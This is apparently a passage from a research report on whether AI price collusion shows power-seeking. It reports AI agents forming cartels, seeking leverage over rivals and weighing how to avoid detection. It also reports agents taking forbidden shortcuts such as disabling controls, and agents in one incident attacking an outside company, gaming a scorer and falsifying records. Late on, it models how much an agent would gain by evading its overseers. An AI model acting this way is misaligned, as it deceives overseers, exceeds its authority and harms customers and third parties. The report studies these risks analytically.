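The rankings also reflect skills unrelated to collusion. Opus 4.8 often left its machine nearly empty and paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it sent a supplier over $9,000 for a worthless "membership." A model that makes these mistakes would probably lose whether or not it colluded.

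GPT-5.5's good record doesn't extend to every GPT model. GPT-5.6 Sol won its Arena round after proposing a price floor and immediately breaking it. Still, GPT-5.5 was a strong competitor and declined every chance to collude, even though colluding could have been profitable. This counts against the view that a capable agent with a profit goal will inevitably form cartels.

### Is leverage over rivals power-seeking?

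Andon Labs describes several Claude models as power-seeking but uses the term inconsistently. Near the start of its report on Opus 4.8, it finds no power-seeking in that model, just after saying that the model formed price cartels. Later in the same report, it lists cartels among the "power seeking business practices" of earlier models. Whether Opus 4.8 is a power-seeker or a clear improvement therefore depends on whether forming cartels counts as power-seeking.

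It makes more sense to treat price-fixing as separate from power-seeking. Each seller in a cartel agrees to a price and can leave at any time, as Sol did. The sellers gain money, which they were instructed to maximize, but no lasting control over anyone.

Controlling a competitor's supply is different from agreeing on prices. Fable 5 saw an opportunity to sell stock to a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain," and planned to use this position to dictate his prices. According to Andon, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used such leverage before. A seller with this control can set a rival's prices one month, cut off its stock the next, or keep the threat in reserve. Fable 5 described the control as a means to profit, and nobody had suggested it. This fits the argument from instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will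 seek things that are useful for many purposes.

This is power over a competitor, which economists call market power. Ordinary firms pursue it constantly. Many wholesalers would like their customers to depend on them, and we don't usually take that as a sign that they will act against their owners. Supply leverage counts as power-seeking in the safety argument's sense only if the agents went beyond what their overseers had authorized. Andon's agents had permission to trade with their competitors and an instruction to do whatever it takes, so it is doubtful that they did. Because the prompt made survival depend on profit, an agent that wanted to keep running for its own reasons would pursue profit in the Arena, but so would one that simply followed the prompt.

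The agents' concern about detection comes closer to supporting the safety argument. Fable 5 valued "plausible deniability," and Opus 4.8 considered whether another seller might report it to the management. The management oversees the agents, and an agent that acts to escape notice is trying to limit what its overseer can correct. But these are passing remarks in long runs, and Andon doesn't report that any model interfered with the reporting tool, hid its accounts or tried to prevent its own shutdown. "Market power" is a more accurate term for the supply schemes than "power-seeking," which suggests a conflict with overseers that nobody observed.

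## Whether stronger optimization brings more collusion or more power-seeking

If agents seek power because power is useful, better optimizers should seek it more, since they are better at working out what is useful. The same reasoning suggests that they should collude more when collusion is profitable. Collusion varied unevenly across successive Claude models in the vending simulation, but the models differed in too many ways for us to say why.

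"Stronger optimization" can mean more reinforcement learning, greater general capability or a longer planning horizon, and a system can have one without another. A Q-learner that has set prices for two million periods has had a lot of reinforcement learning, but it can only pick prices. A language model told that only today's profit counts can still explain how price wars work, but it has no reason to avoid one.

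Economic theory makes a clear prediction only about sellers' time horizons, since impatient sellers gain by undercutting. Greater capability could increase or reduce collusion. It may help a seller foresee retaliation, but it may also help the seller find profitable price changes that Q-learners missed, and the Q-learners' collusion depended partly on missing them. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that plan and care about later outcomes, so reinforcement learning is relevant to the argument only if it produces such systems.

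### Longer horizons

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the horizon directly. They placed language-model agents in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues and wrote a discount factor into each agent's prompt. The factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic agents, so later profit counted for nothing for the myopic ones. The model, the market and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each.

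| Sellers | Average price, DeepSeek-R1 | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Two patient agents told to avoid collusion | not tested | 1.04 |

The DeepSeek agents behaved much as theory predicts. Two myopic sellers charged the competitive price, two patient ones charged 22 percent more, and a mixed pair's prices fell in between. Fish and colleagues found almost no effect when they told agents that earlier profit is better, but a discount factor of zero is a much clearer instruction.

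GPT-5-mini reacted more strongly and less sensibly. If both sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, they would capture only about 14 percent of the possible gain in profit, compared with 91 percent at 1.80. The myopic sellers charged barely more than their cost of 1. Under the demand function, either could have more than tripled its profit in the same period by raising its own price to about 1.33. The horizon in the prompt moved prices in the expected direction, but these agents did not optimize well over either horizon.

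Telling the patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, brought them down from 2.31 to 1.04. Their long horizon did not lead them to ignore the instruction. But the instruction came in the same prompt as the goal, so the result doesn't show whether patient agents would accept a correction after they had started to profit.

Collusion also depended on what the rival could see. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, and then punishes it permanently, the discount factor that collusion requires becomes

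(D − M)/[(D − M) + ρ(M − N)],

where D, M and N are again the profits from undercutting, from the monopoly price and from the competitive price. With the usual numbers, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.77 if the rival notices one cut in five. The DeepSeek agents' average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when one of them couldn't see the other's past prices. Collusion also failed when a patient DeepSeek agent met a Q-learner that had already been through training. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods and stayed fairly close to the competitive level.

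### More reinforcement learning in pricing

In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared table-based Q-learning with two neural-network methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization, in several two-seller markets. The newer methods generally settled closer to the competitive price, although some economists had expected that if simple programs can learn to collude, more advanced ones will collude more. The newer methods also soon earned more than trained Q-learners when the two kinds competed.

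Exploration may explain the difference. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the lower prices of methods like proximal policy optimization to how they explore while learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other learners that reached high prices only when their exploration was limited. But Frick's soft actor-critic sellers used neural networks and still reached prices above the competitive level, so an advanced method doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

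These studies compare different kinds of learners. Training the same learner for longer can also move prices either way. Frick's sellers charged more after 50,000 periods than after 10,000. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found the reverse in a market with identical goods. Programs that learned only from their own profits started with high prices and took between 100,000 and ten million periods to lower them to the competitive level. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm had reached that level.

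The same researchers let language models compete against copies of themselves. The models kept prices high when they set a price every period and could see the full record of both sellers' prices. When they instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally chose the probability of charging each price, prices moved towards the competitive level. How a firm sets up a model can therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

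### Differences between language models

Lee kept the set-up fixed and changed the models. Four sellers competed in an enlarged version of the 2020 market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' P1 prompt and a table of the last 20 periods, and the sellers couldn't communicate. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven mixes: four with a single model, six with two sellers each from two models, and one with all four models. Each mix had 20 runs of 200 periods.

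| Model | Share of possible profit gain, four copies | Average price, four copies | Price cuts in reply to a new undercut, after period 30, all mixes | Cost per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 18% | $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 22% | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 31% | $0.30 |
| GPT-5-nano | −15% | 2.62 | 30% | $0.05 |

GPT-5-nano's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost most of their customers, not because they competed. Four of the 20 Gemini-only markets stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opened, and each seller in those markets earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

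Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, and that it differs even between models of roughly equal capability. The models clearly differ in how much they collude, but the evidence that they are roughly equal in capability is weaker. The most expensive model costs 20 times as much to use as the cheapest, and Lee reports no separate test of their abilities. Comparing four models from four developers also can't show whether collusion rises with capability.

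One measure of skill is how much each model earned against the others in the mixed markets. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers more than Gemini sellers, and all three more than GPT sellers. Yet DeepSeek colluded much less with copies of itself than Claude or Gemini did. A seller that charges 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Their high prices lasted partly because no seller took advantage of this. A better optimizer might have done so and ended the collusion.

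Mixing models had no consistent effect. The sellers captured 92 percent of the possible gain when Gemini competed with Claude, but only 2 percent when all four models competed. On average, the difference between mixed and single-model markets was small enough to be due to chance.

Keppo and colleagues come closer to a test of capability, because they paired their 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model. The average price fell only from 1.80 to 1.78, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model usually held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow. But they didn't pair two small models, so we can't tell whether small models collude less with each other.

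### Instrumental behavior during training

The most direct evidence on training and power-seeking comes from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released many intermediate versions. The model first learned to imitate example answers, and then to favor better answers over worse ones. Last came reinforcement learning on problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 versions from these stages. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

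The OLMo-3 study used a benchmark from He, Li and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark contains 76 written scenarios that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In one, the model manages a project that is falling behind and must report to a boss who may replace it. Both studies score what a model writes, not what it does, using a second language model to judge whether each answer shows the behavior in question. In the OLMo-3 study, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or higher counted as instrumental.

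| Version of OLMo-3-7B-Think | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training, just before reinforcement learning | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. The rise is not good evidence against reinforcement learning, because more than half of it happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 could easily be noise. The rest of the rise amounts to six scenarios, the rate at step 200 is well above those on either side, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers at that step.

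The decline is more convincing because it continued over many versions and the two judges agreed on 88 percent of the final version's answers. The rate for a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, also fell, from 35.5 percent after imitation training to 22.4 percent at the end. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models more instrumental regardless of what it rewards. But the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reason at greater length before they answer, the judge may have seen less of what they would have proposed.

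The reward probably matters more than the amount of training. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct mathematics answers gives it little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Training on human feedback may have a different effect. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and that larger models more often preferred to preserve their goals. OLMo-3 shows a similar pattern for size. The 32-billion-parameter version had the higher rate both after imitation training and at the end of training, although the gap at the end would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, size and reinforcement learning may have opposite effects.

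### What agents do with tools

A model may write about evading shutdown without doing it when it has the means. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent could fix a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. In another, it could disable the control that was about to end a training run. The researchers scored each run by checking the state of the files and systems afterwards, so the main result did not depend on a judge's interpretation of what the agent wrote.

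The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. They took it in 4 of 210 baseline runs and in 37 of 210 runs where the official route was blocked. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it less often if it didn't help with the task, which suggests that usefulness affected their choices. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The study was not designed to vary capability, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are both highly capable, so capability alone was not enough to produce the behavior.

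### Measuring both in the same models

None of the studies discussed here measures collusion and power-seeking together. The closest comparison is Opus 4.6, which organized a cartel in the vending simulation but took no forbidden shortcut in the computer tasks. However, agents in the vending simulation had instructions to do whatever it takes, while the computer tasks came with written rules. An agent that simply follows instructions could behave in both ways.

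A better experiment would use several training stages of one model family, such as OLMo-3, in at least two sizes, and test every version in both a pricing market and a set of computer tasks. The prompt would tell the agent to consider only immediate results in half of the runs and the results of a whole year in the other half. This would separate the effects of reinforcement learning, size and time horizon. The experiment should run both settings with and without a rule against the harmful strategy, so that differences in the instructions can't explain the results.

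The pricing runs should include a rival that never responds to price cuts and one that punishes them. An agent that keeps its price high against both is missing the profit it could make by undercutting the first, whereas one that undercuts only the first is responding to the threat of retaliation. The computer tasks should include controls that could shut the agent down, and the researchers should score what the agent did. They would also need to check that each version can complete the tasks honestly, since a weak model might leave the controls alone only because it lacks the skill to change them. The experiment would need about 430 runs per condition to reliably distinguish a 5 percent rate of tampering from a 10 percent rate.

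If collusion and power-seeking both come from optimization, versions of the agents that collude more should also tamper with the controls more, especially when they have long horizons. If colluding agents are faithfully serving their firms, collusion could increase with capability and horizon while tampering stayed rare wherever the rules forbade it. If high prices come from imperfect learning, they should fall as the models get better at finding profitable price cuts, whether or not tampering changes.

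## How harming customers differs from resisting overseers

Until someone runs such an experiment, the inference from collusion to power-seeking depends on how similar the two are. In both, an agent may do harm in a way that nobody chose for it, but they differ in at least six respects.

| | Two colluding pricing programs | An agent that resists its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | Customers | The people who are supposed to control the agent |
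| Does the principal approve? | Usually, where the collusion is lawful | Usually not |
| What can the agent do? | Set prices | Interfere with people's ability to correct it |
| Does it need other agents? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What is the gain good for? | Profit | Almost any goal |
| Does it resist correction? | Nobody tried to correct it | Yes |

Anyone who treats collusion as evidence of power-seeking has to argue that these differences don't matter. There are arguments for dismissing each difference, but some are much better than others.

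### Customers, firms and overseers

Colluding programs harm customers because their reward doesn't include customers' losses. Customers lose more than sellers gain, so collusion would lower the reward if those losses were fully subtracted from it. That change wouldn't stop a program from resisting its overseers. If Bostrom is right about goal preservation, a program that cared about customers would resist anyone who tried to make it care only about profit. An agent can also ignore customers and still defer to its overseers. For example, the GPT-5-mini sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested gave up their high prices when the prompt told them to avoid collusion.

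The best reply is that a profit reward also has no term for a regulator's authority or a manager's right to switch the program off, so a program that maximizes it has no more reason to respect these than to spare customers. This is a good reply for programs shaped only by their reward. It is weaker for language models, because developers train them to follow instructions, and that training protects the people who give the instructions better than it protects other people.

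A colluding agent usually does what its firm wants, so the case involves no conflict between the agent and whoever deployed it. A Q-learner takes no account of its firm's wishes, and such an agent is arguably dangerous even while its behavior happens to match them. But a Q-learner has no way to find out that its firm disapproves, so it can't be said to have overridden an objection.

### Prices as the only available action

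The sellers in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues could only choose among 15 prices, none of which affected anyone's ability to change or stop the program. We therefore learn nothing from the fact that no seller resisted correction.

This restriction may not last. An agent that runs a whole business needs email and a bank account, and in the vending simulation some agents used such freedom to seek leverage over their rivals. Agents with more options will probably use some of them in ways nobody intended. Pricing experiments are a poor guide to which options they will use, though, because Q-learners find their strategies through practice, and nobody would let an agent practice evading shutdown. A planning agent wouldn't need practice, but Carlsmith points out that it will seek power only if it considers a plan for doing so. It may never consider one, even if it understands that power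 would be useful.

### Acting alone or together

Collusion takes at least two sellers, and any of them can end it by undercutting the others. An agent doesn't necessarily need anyone's cooperation to disable a control meant to stop it, so overseers can't rely on the kind of rivalry that can break up a cartel.

Agents might also resist overseers as a group, and the comparison with collusion supports the argument more in this case. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be impossible to correct even if each agent accepts correction on its own. If pricing programs can learn to coordinate without exchanging a message, overseers can't assume that preventing agents from communicating will stop them from acting together.

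The sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied mostly stopped colluding when they met new partners and could no longer learn. Sellers that can't cooperate with a new partner in the same market have not acquired a general ability to organize. Language-model agents are a better example of that ability, since they can propose a plan to a new partner in plain words.

### Profit and all-purpose gains

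Instrumental convergence is about things that are useful for many different goals, but in the simulations profit is the goal itself. The program can't spend the money, which belongs to the firm, and earning a lot in one period gives it no more options in the next.

However, an agent with its own account could use the proceeds of a cartel for almost anything, such as buying computing power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives money as an example of power for this reason. The paper also tries to prove that power is useful for most goals. If the proof holds, one could argue that a profit-seeking agent is likely to seek power simply because most agents are.

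### What the theorems about optimal policies say

Turner and colleagues study a single agent in a world with finitely many states. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is optimal if it collects as much reward over time as possible.

They measure the power an agent has in a state s by how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

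power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in s. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

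"Most" reward functions here means most of the ways to rearrange any given reward function's numbers among the states. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, doing task A or doing task B. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them, so an optimal agent stays on in the other four. With nine tasks instead of two, staying on would be optimal in 90 percent of the arrangements.

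Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Under most ways of assigning rewards, such an agent avoids any given state that it could never leave. Since being switched off is usually such a state, they conclude that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

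### One reward among many

The same result gives the wrong answer for collusion. Turner and colleagues don't discuss pricing, but we can apply their reasoning to a seller with 15 permitted prices, including 1.925 and 1.473, whose rival plays the grim trigger. If the seller always charges 1.925, both prices stay there. If it ever charges anything else, the rival charges 1.473 from then on, and the seller can settle at any of its 15 prices.

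The seller can thus end up in 16 situations, and only one of them is continued collusion. If we rearrange the rewards, the highest is equally likely to fall on any of the 16 (ignoring ties), so abandoning collusion is optimal in 15 out of every 16 arrangements. Rewarding the seller for profit is one of the exceptions, because it earns 0.337 per period at the shared monopoly price and at most 0.223 against a rival that charges 1.473.

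A statement that is true of most reward functions can be false of the one a firm uses. Most of the rearrangements are rewards that no firm would choose, such as one that is highest when the seller charges less than the competitive price. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

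Arguments that AI will seek power could be right about agents that maximize profit. A seller earns nothing once it is switched off, so if its environment contained an off switch and a way to block it, the profit-maximizing policy might well block it. But we would know this from calculating profits, and neither counting reward functions nor observing collusion would add to that evidence.

The theorems also describe optimal policies, which the simulated sellers didn't find. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to less capable agents, but they leave that for future work. They say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power in their sense take power from others.

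### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue those means. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

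The simulated sellers have no such competing concerns. They adopted a useful strategy, which supports the inference that agents will pursue what is useful to them, but only for agents with a single goal, whereas Thorstad's doubts are about agents with several.

One of his three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to protect whales also has a reason to stay on. This objection matters for Carlsmith's full argument, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether agents will resist their overseers, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown is already resisting them.

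Another objection is that the same counting supports implausible conclusions. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there, so we could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same, then the number of states is a bad guide to what agents will do, including in the shutdown case. The pricing example has the same weakness. With 200 permitted prices instead of 15, the share of arrangements that favor abandoning collusion rises from 15/16 to 200/201, although the market has hardly changed.

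Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on the goals they have, not on rearrangements of them. He would help an old lady across the street. Most rearrangements of his values would favor harming her, since there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but he was never close to having those values. Similarly, we can't assume that a trained AI system could easily have ended up with any possible arrangement of its goals.

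For pricing programs this last objection seems decisive, because someone chose the reward and we know what it is. It is weaker for language models, because nobody writes down their goals and training may produce some that nobody wanted. Thorstad thinks that such models understand human values too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons. That answer is weak evidence of how a model will behave, since Claude Fable 5 also gave moral reasons against price-fixing and then considered proposing it later in the same run.

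### A qualified defense

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth despite these criticisms. He models an agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, rather than collecting rewards from a series of states. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He then asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals and so had no reason to expect it to value any one outcome more than another.

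If one option allows everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the wider one. If the wider option extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at some risk. Staying switched on is roughly an example. An agent that is still running can choose to do nothing, so it can bring about nearly everything that would have happened without it, and much more.

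Few real choices are this clear, because most options involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Which option gives the agent more useful power can depend on its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the others equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose A, because B leaves an 8 percent chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, because its chance is 25 percent under B and 11 percent under A.

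A seller deciding whether to collude or undercut faces this kind of trade-off. It can make a large profit today by undercutting, or forgo that profit to keep its rival's future cooperation. Neither option offers everything the other does, so Tarsney's positive results don't predict that an agent with unknown goals would collude.

The results are more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. Most agents would find that attractive whatever their goals, unless pursuing it meant giving up too much or they were already well off. A program that shares a market with a rival is far from this position. Tarsney himself says that we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world where many others hold power and taking it is risky.

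One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever anyone suggested. Each has complete power over the toppings, and nobody loses by it. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and won't give way. A firm and its pricing program both pursue high profits, so the program's control over prices takes nothing from the firm until their aims diverge.

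Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad attacks the assumption that real AI systems will have goals anything like randomly chosen ones, but Tarsney doesn't argue for that assumption. When we know that a program's goal is profit, neither gives us a reason to count other possible goals, so we can ask how much profit the program would gain by resisting correction.

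### What avoiding correction would be worth

The numbers in this example are this report's own. Two sellers each earn 0.3375 per period when they collude and 0.223 when they compete. With a discount factor of 0.95, permanent collusion is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75 to each seller, compared with 0.223/0.05 = 4.46 for permanent competition.

Now suppose that after every period there is a 10 percent chance that an overseer steps in and restores competition for good. The value V of colluding under this threat satisfies

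V = 0.3375 + 0.95 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 4.46),

which gives V ≈ 5.25. If a seller could remove the threat at no cost, it would gain 6.75 − 5.25 = 1.5, or almost seven periods of competitive profit.

The strongest link between collusion and power-seeking is that an agent profiting from collusion has a reason to resist an overseer who might stop it. The agent would have this reason even if it neither valued its own survival nor disliked being corrected. The same reasoning applies to any other profitable conduct that an overseer might stop.

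But the 1.5 only measures how useful it would be to avoid correction. Several things must be added before an agent would act on it:

1. The agent must be able to foresee the correction. A Q-learner whose only information is the last pair of prices has no representation of an overseer, and it can't learn from a permanent correction in time to prevent it.
2. It must have some way to make correction less likely, and must consider using it.
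3. It must care about profit far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.5, collusion is still worthwhile under a grim trigger, but avoiding correction is worth only about 0.02. An agent can therefore be patient enough to collude and have almost no reason to resist.
4. The attempt must be likely enough to succeed. If a failed attempt leads to immediate and permanent competition, the agent needs a success rate of at least 34 percent. If it leads to a shutdown that the agent values at zero, it needs 78 percent.
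5. Nothing more acceptable may work nearly as well. Suppose the overseer only reacts to prices above 1.77. A pair of sellers that stayed at 1.77 would keep 85 percent of the gain from collusion, worth about 6.4 to each of them, without interfering with anyone.
6. The agent must not be too averse to what the attempt involves, such as lying or breaking into a computer.

Most of these conditions follow Carlsmith's later account of when an AI system would have good reason to seek power. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she would want the money if she had to spend the rest of her life in hiding, how much she likes her job, how she feels about stealing and how afraid she is of getting caught. We can change any of these without making her indifferent to money.

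Carlsmith adds that several of the conditions matter much less if a system is capable enough to take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method it didn't mind using. We can't learn from the pricing example whether such systems will exist.

It also matters who the overseer is. If a regulator restored competition, the firm would lose the same 1.5 as the agent. An agent that evades the regulator on the firm's behalf is resisting an overseer in the wider sense, and may be breaking the law, but it is still serving the firm loyally, like an accountant who hides a client's income from the tax office. The agent would be disloyal if the firm itself ordered lower prices and the agent worked to keep them high.

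### The Hugging Face incident

A real case from July 2026 comes much closer to resisting overseers than any pricing experiment does. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many found a way to communicate, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research nonprofit METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

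The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some tasks were impossible to solve, by mistake, and agents given one often looked for another way to get a passing score. According to the investigators, the attack seemed aimed more at finding out how the automated scorer worked than at stealing answers.

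The agents differed from colluding sellers in most relevant ways. They had a wide choice of actions, and OpenAI had not authorized the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents also gained access to systems that nobody had meant them to control, which is power-seeking by the definition used here. Gaining this access was a means to an unrelated goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

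The agents also cooperated in a way that the theory of collusion doesn't explain. In that theory, a seller keeps its price high because it expects to earn more that way, but some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that "We should obey collective." According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents contributed to this deference. If so, the agents cooperated partly out of habit from training and didn't have to work out that cooperating would benefit them.

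The evidence on resistance to correction is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators analyzed were interested in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But the scorer checked their work for OpenAI, so fooling it would also have misled OpenAI. Anderson reports that OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. This was persistent, but OpenAI had not told them to stop.

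Observers disagree about how alarming the incident was. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover," according to Mother Jones. Anderson emphasizes that the agents kept to the unambitious goal of doing well on their tests. Both can be right, because even this narrow goal led hundreds of agents to break into another company's systems. That should worry people who expected only ambitious agents to be dangerous. But nothing in the report by Wijk and colleagues suggests that the agents sought control for use beyond the tests.

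The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the records. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have. OpenAI had also switched off some of its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks, according to Anderson, so agents under normal supervision might behave differently. The investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

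Even so, the incident is much stronger evidence than price collusion is that agents will knowingly go beyond what their overseers have authorized. The agents in the pricing simulations had no instructions they could overstep and no overseer they could mislead.

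## What collusion teaches about the safety of many interacting agents

Price collusion is a harm that comes from agents interacting, which matters for safety even if it is no evidence that AI will seek power. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, it charged close to the most profitable price, as its user would have wanted. Testing an agent alone can't reveal collusion, because there is no competition to weaken. Testing it against a standard opponent might not reveal the problem either. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied lost most of their overcharge when they met unfamiliar partners, so they would probably have passed such a test.

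### Testing agents one at a time

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact. It distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two programs managing one shop's stock both reorder the same item. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want, and the standard example comes from markets.

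One of their examples of conflict is a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. A fisher who takes less today behaves much like a seller who keeps its price at 1.925, because both give up an immediate gain in the hope that others will too. A test that measured only how readily agents cooperate would give both the same score, even though the fishers' restraint preserves the stock they all depend on and the sellers' restraint harms customers through high prices.

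Training against one failure can encourage another. Anderson expects that training agents to work together will make collusion more likely, and that training them to compete will make them more exploitative. Anthropic said its Claude models lied and formed cartels in the vending simulation partly because of training meant to make them resistant to hostile agents. When Anthropic left this and some business training out for Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found less price-fixing, but still some. Anderson's claim that the behavior disappeared is therefore too strong.

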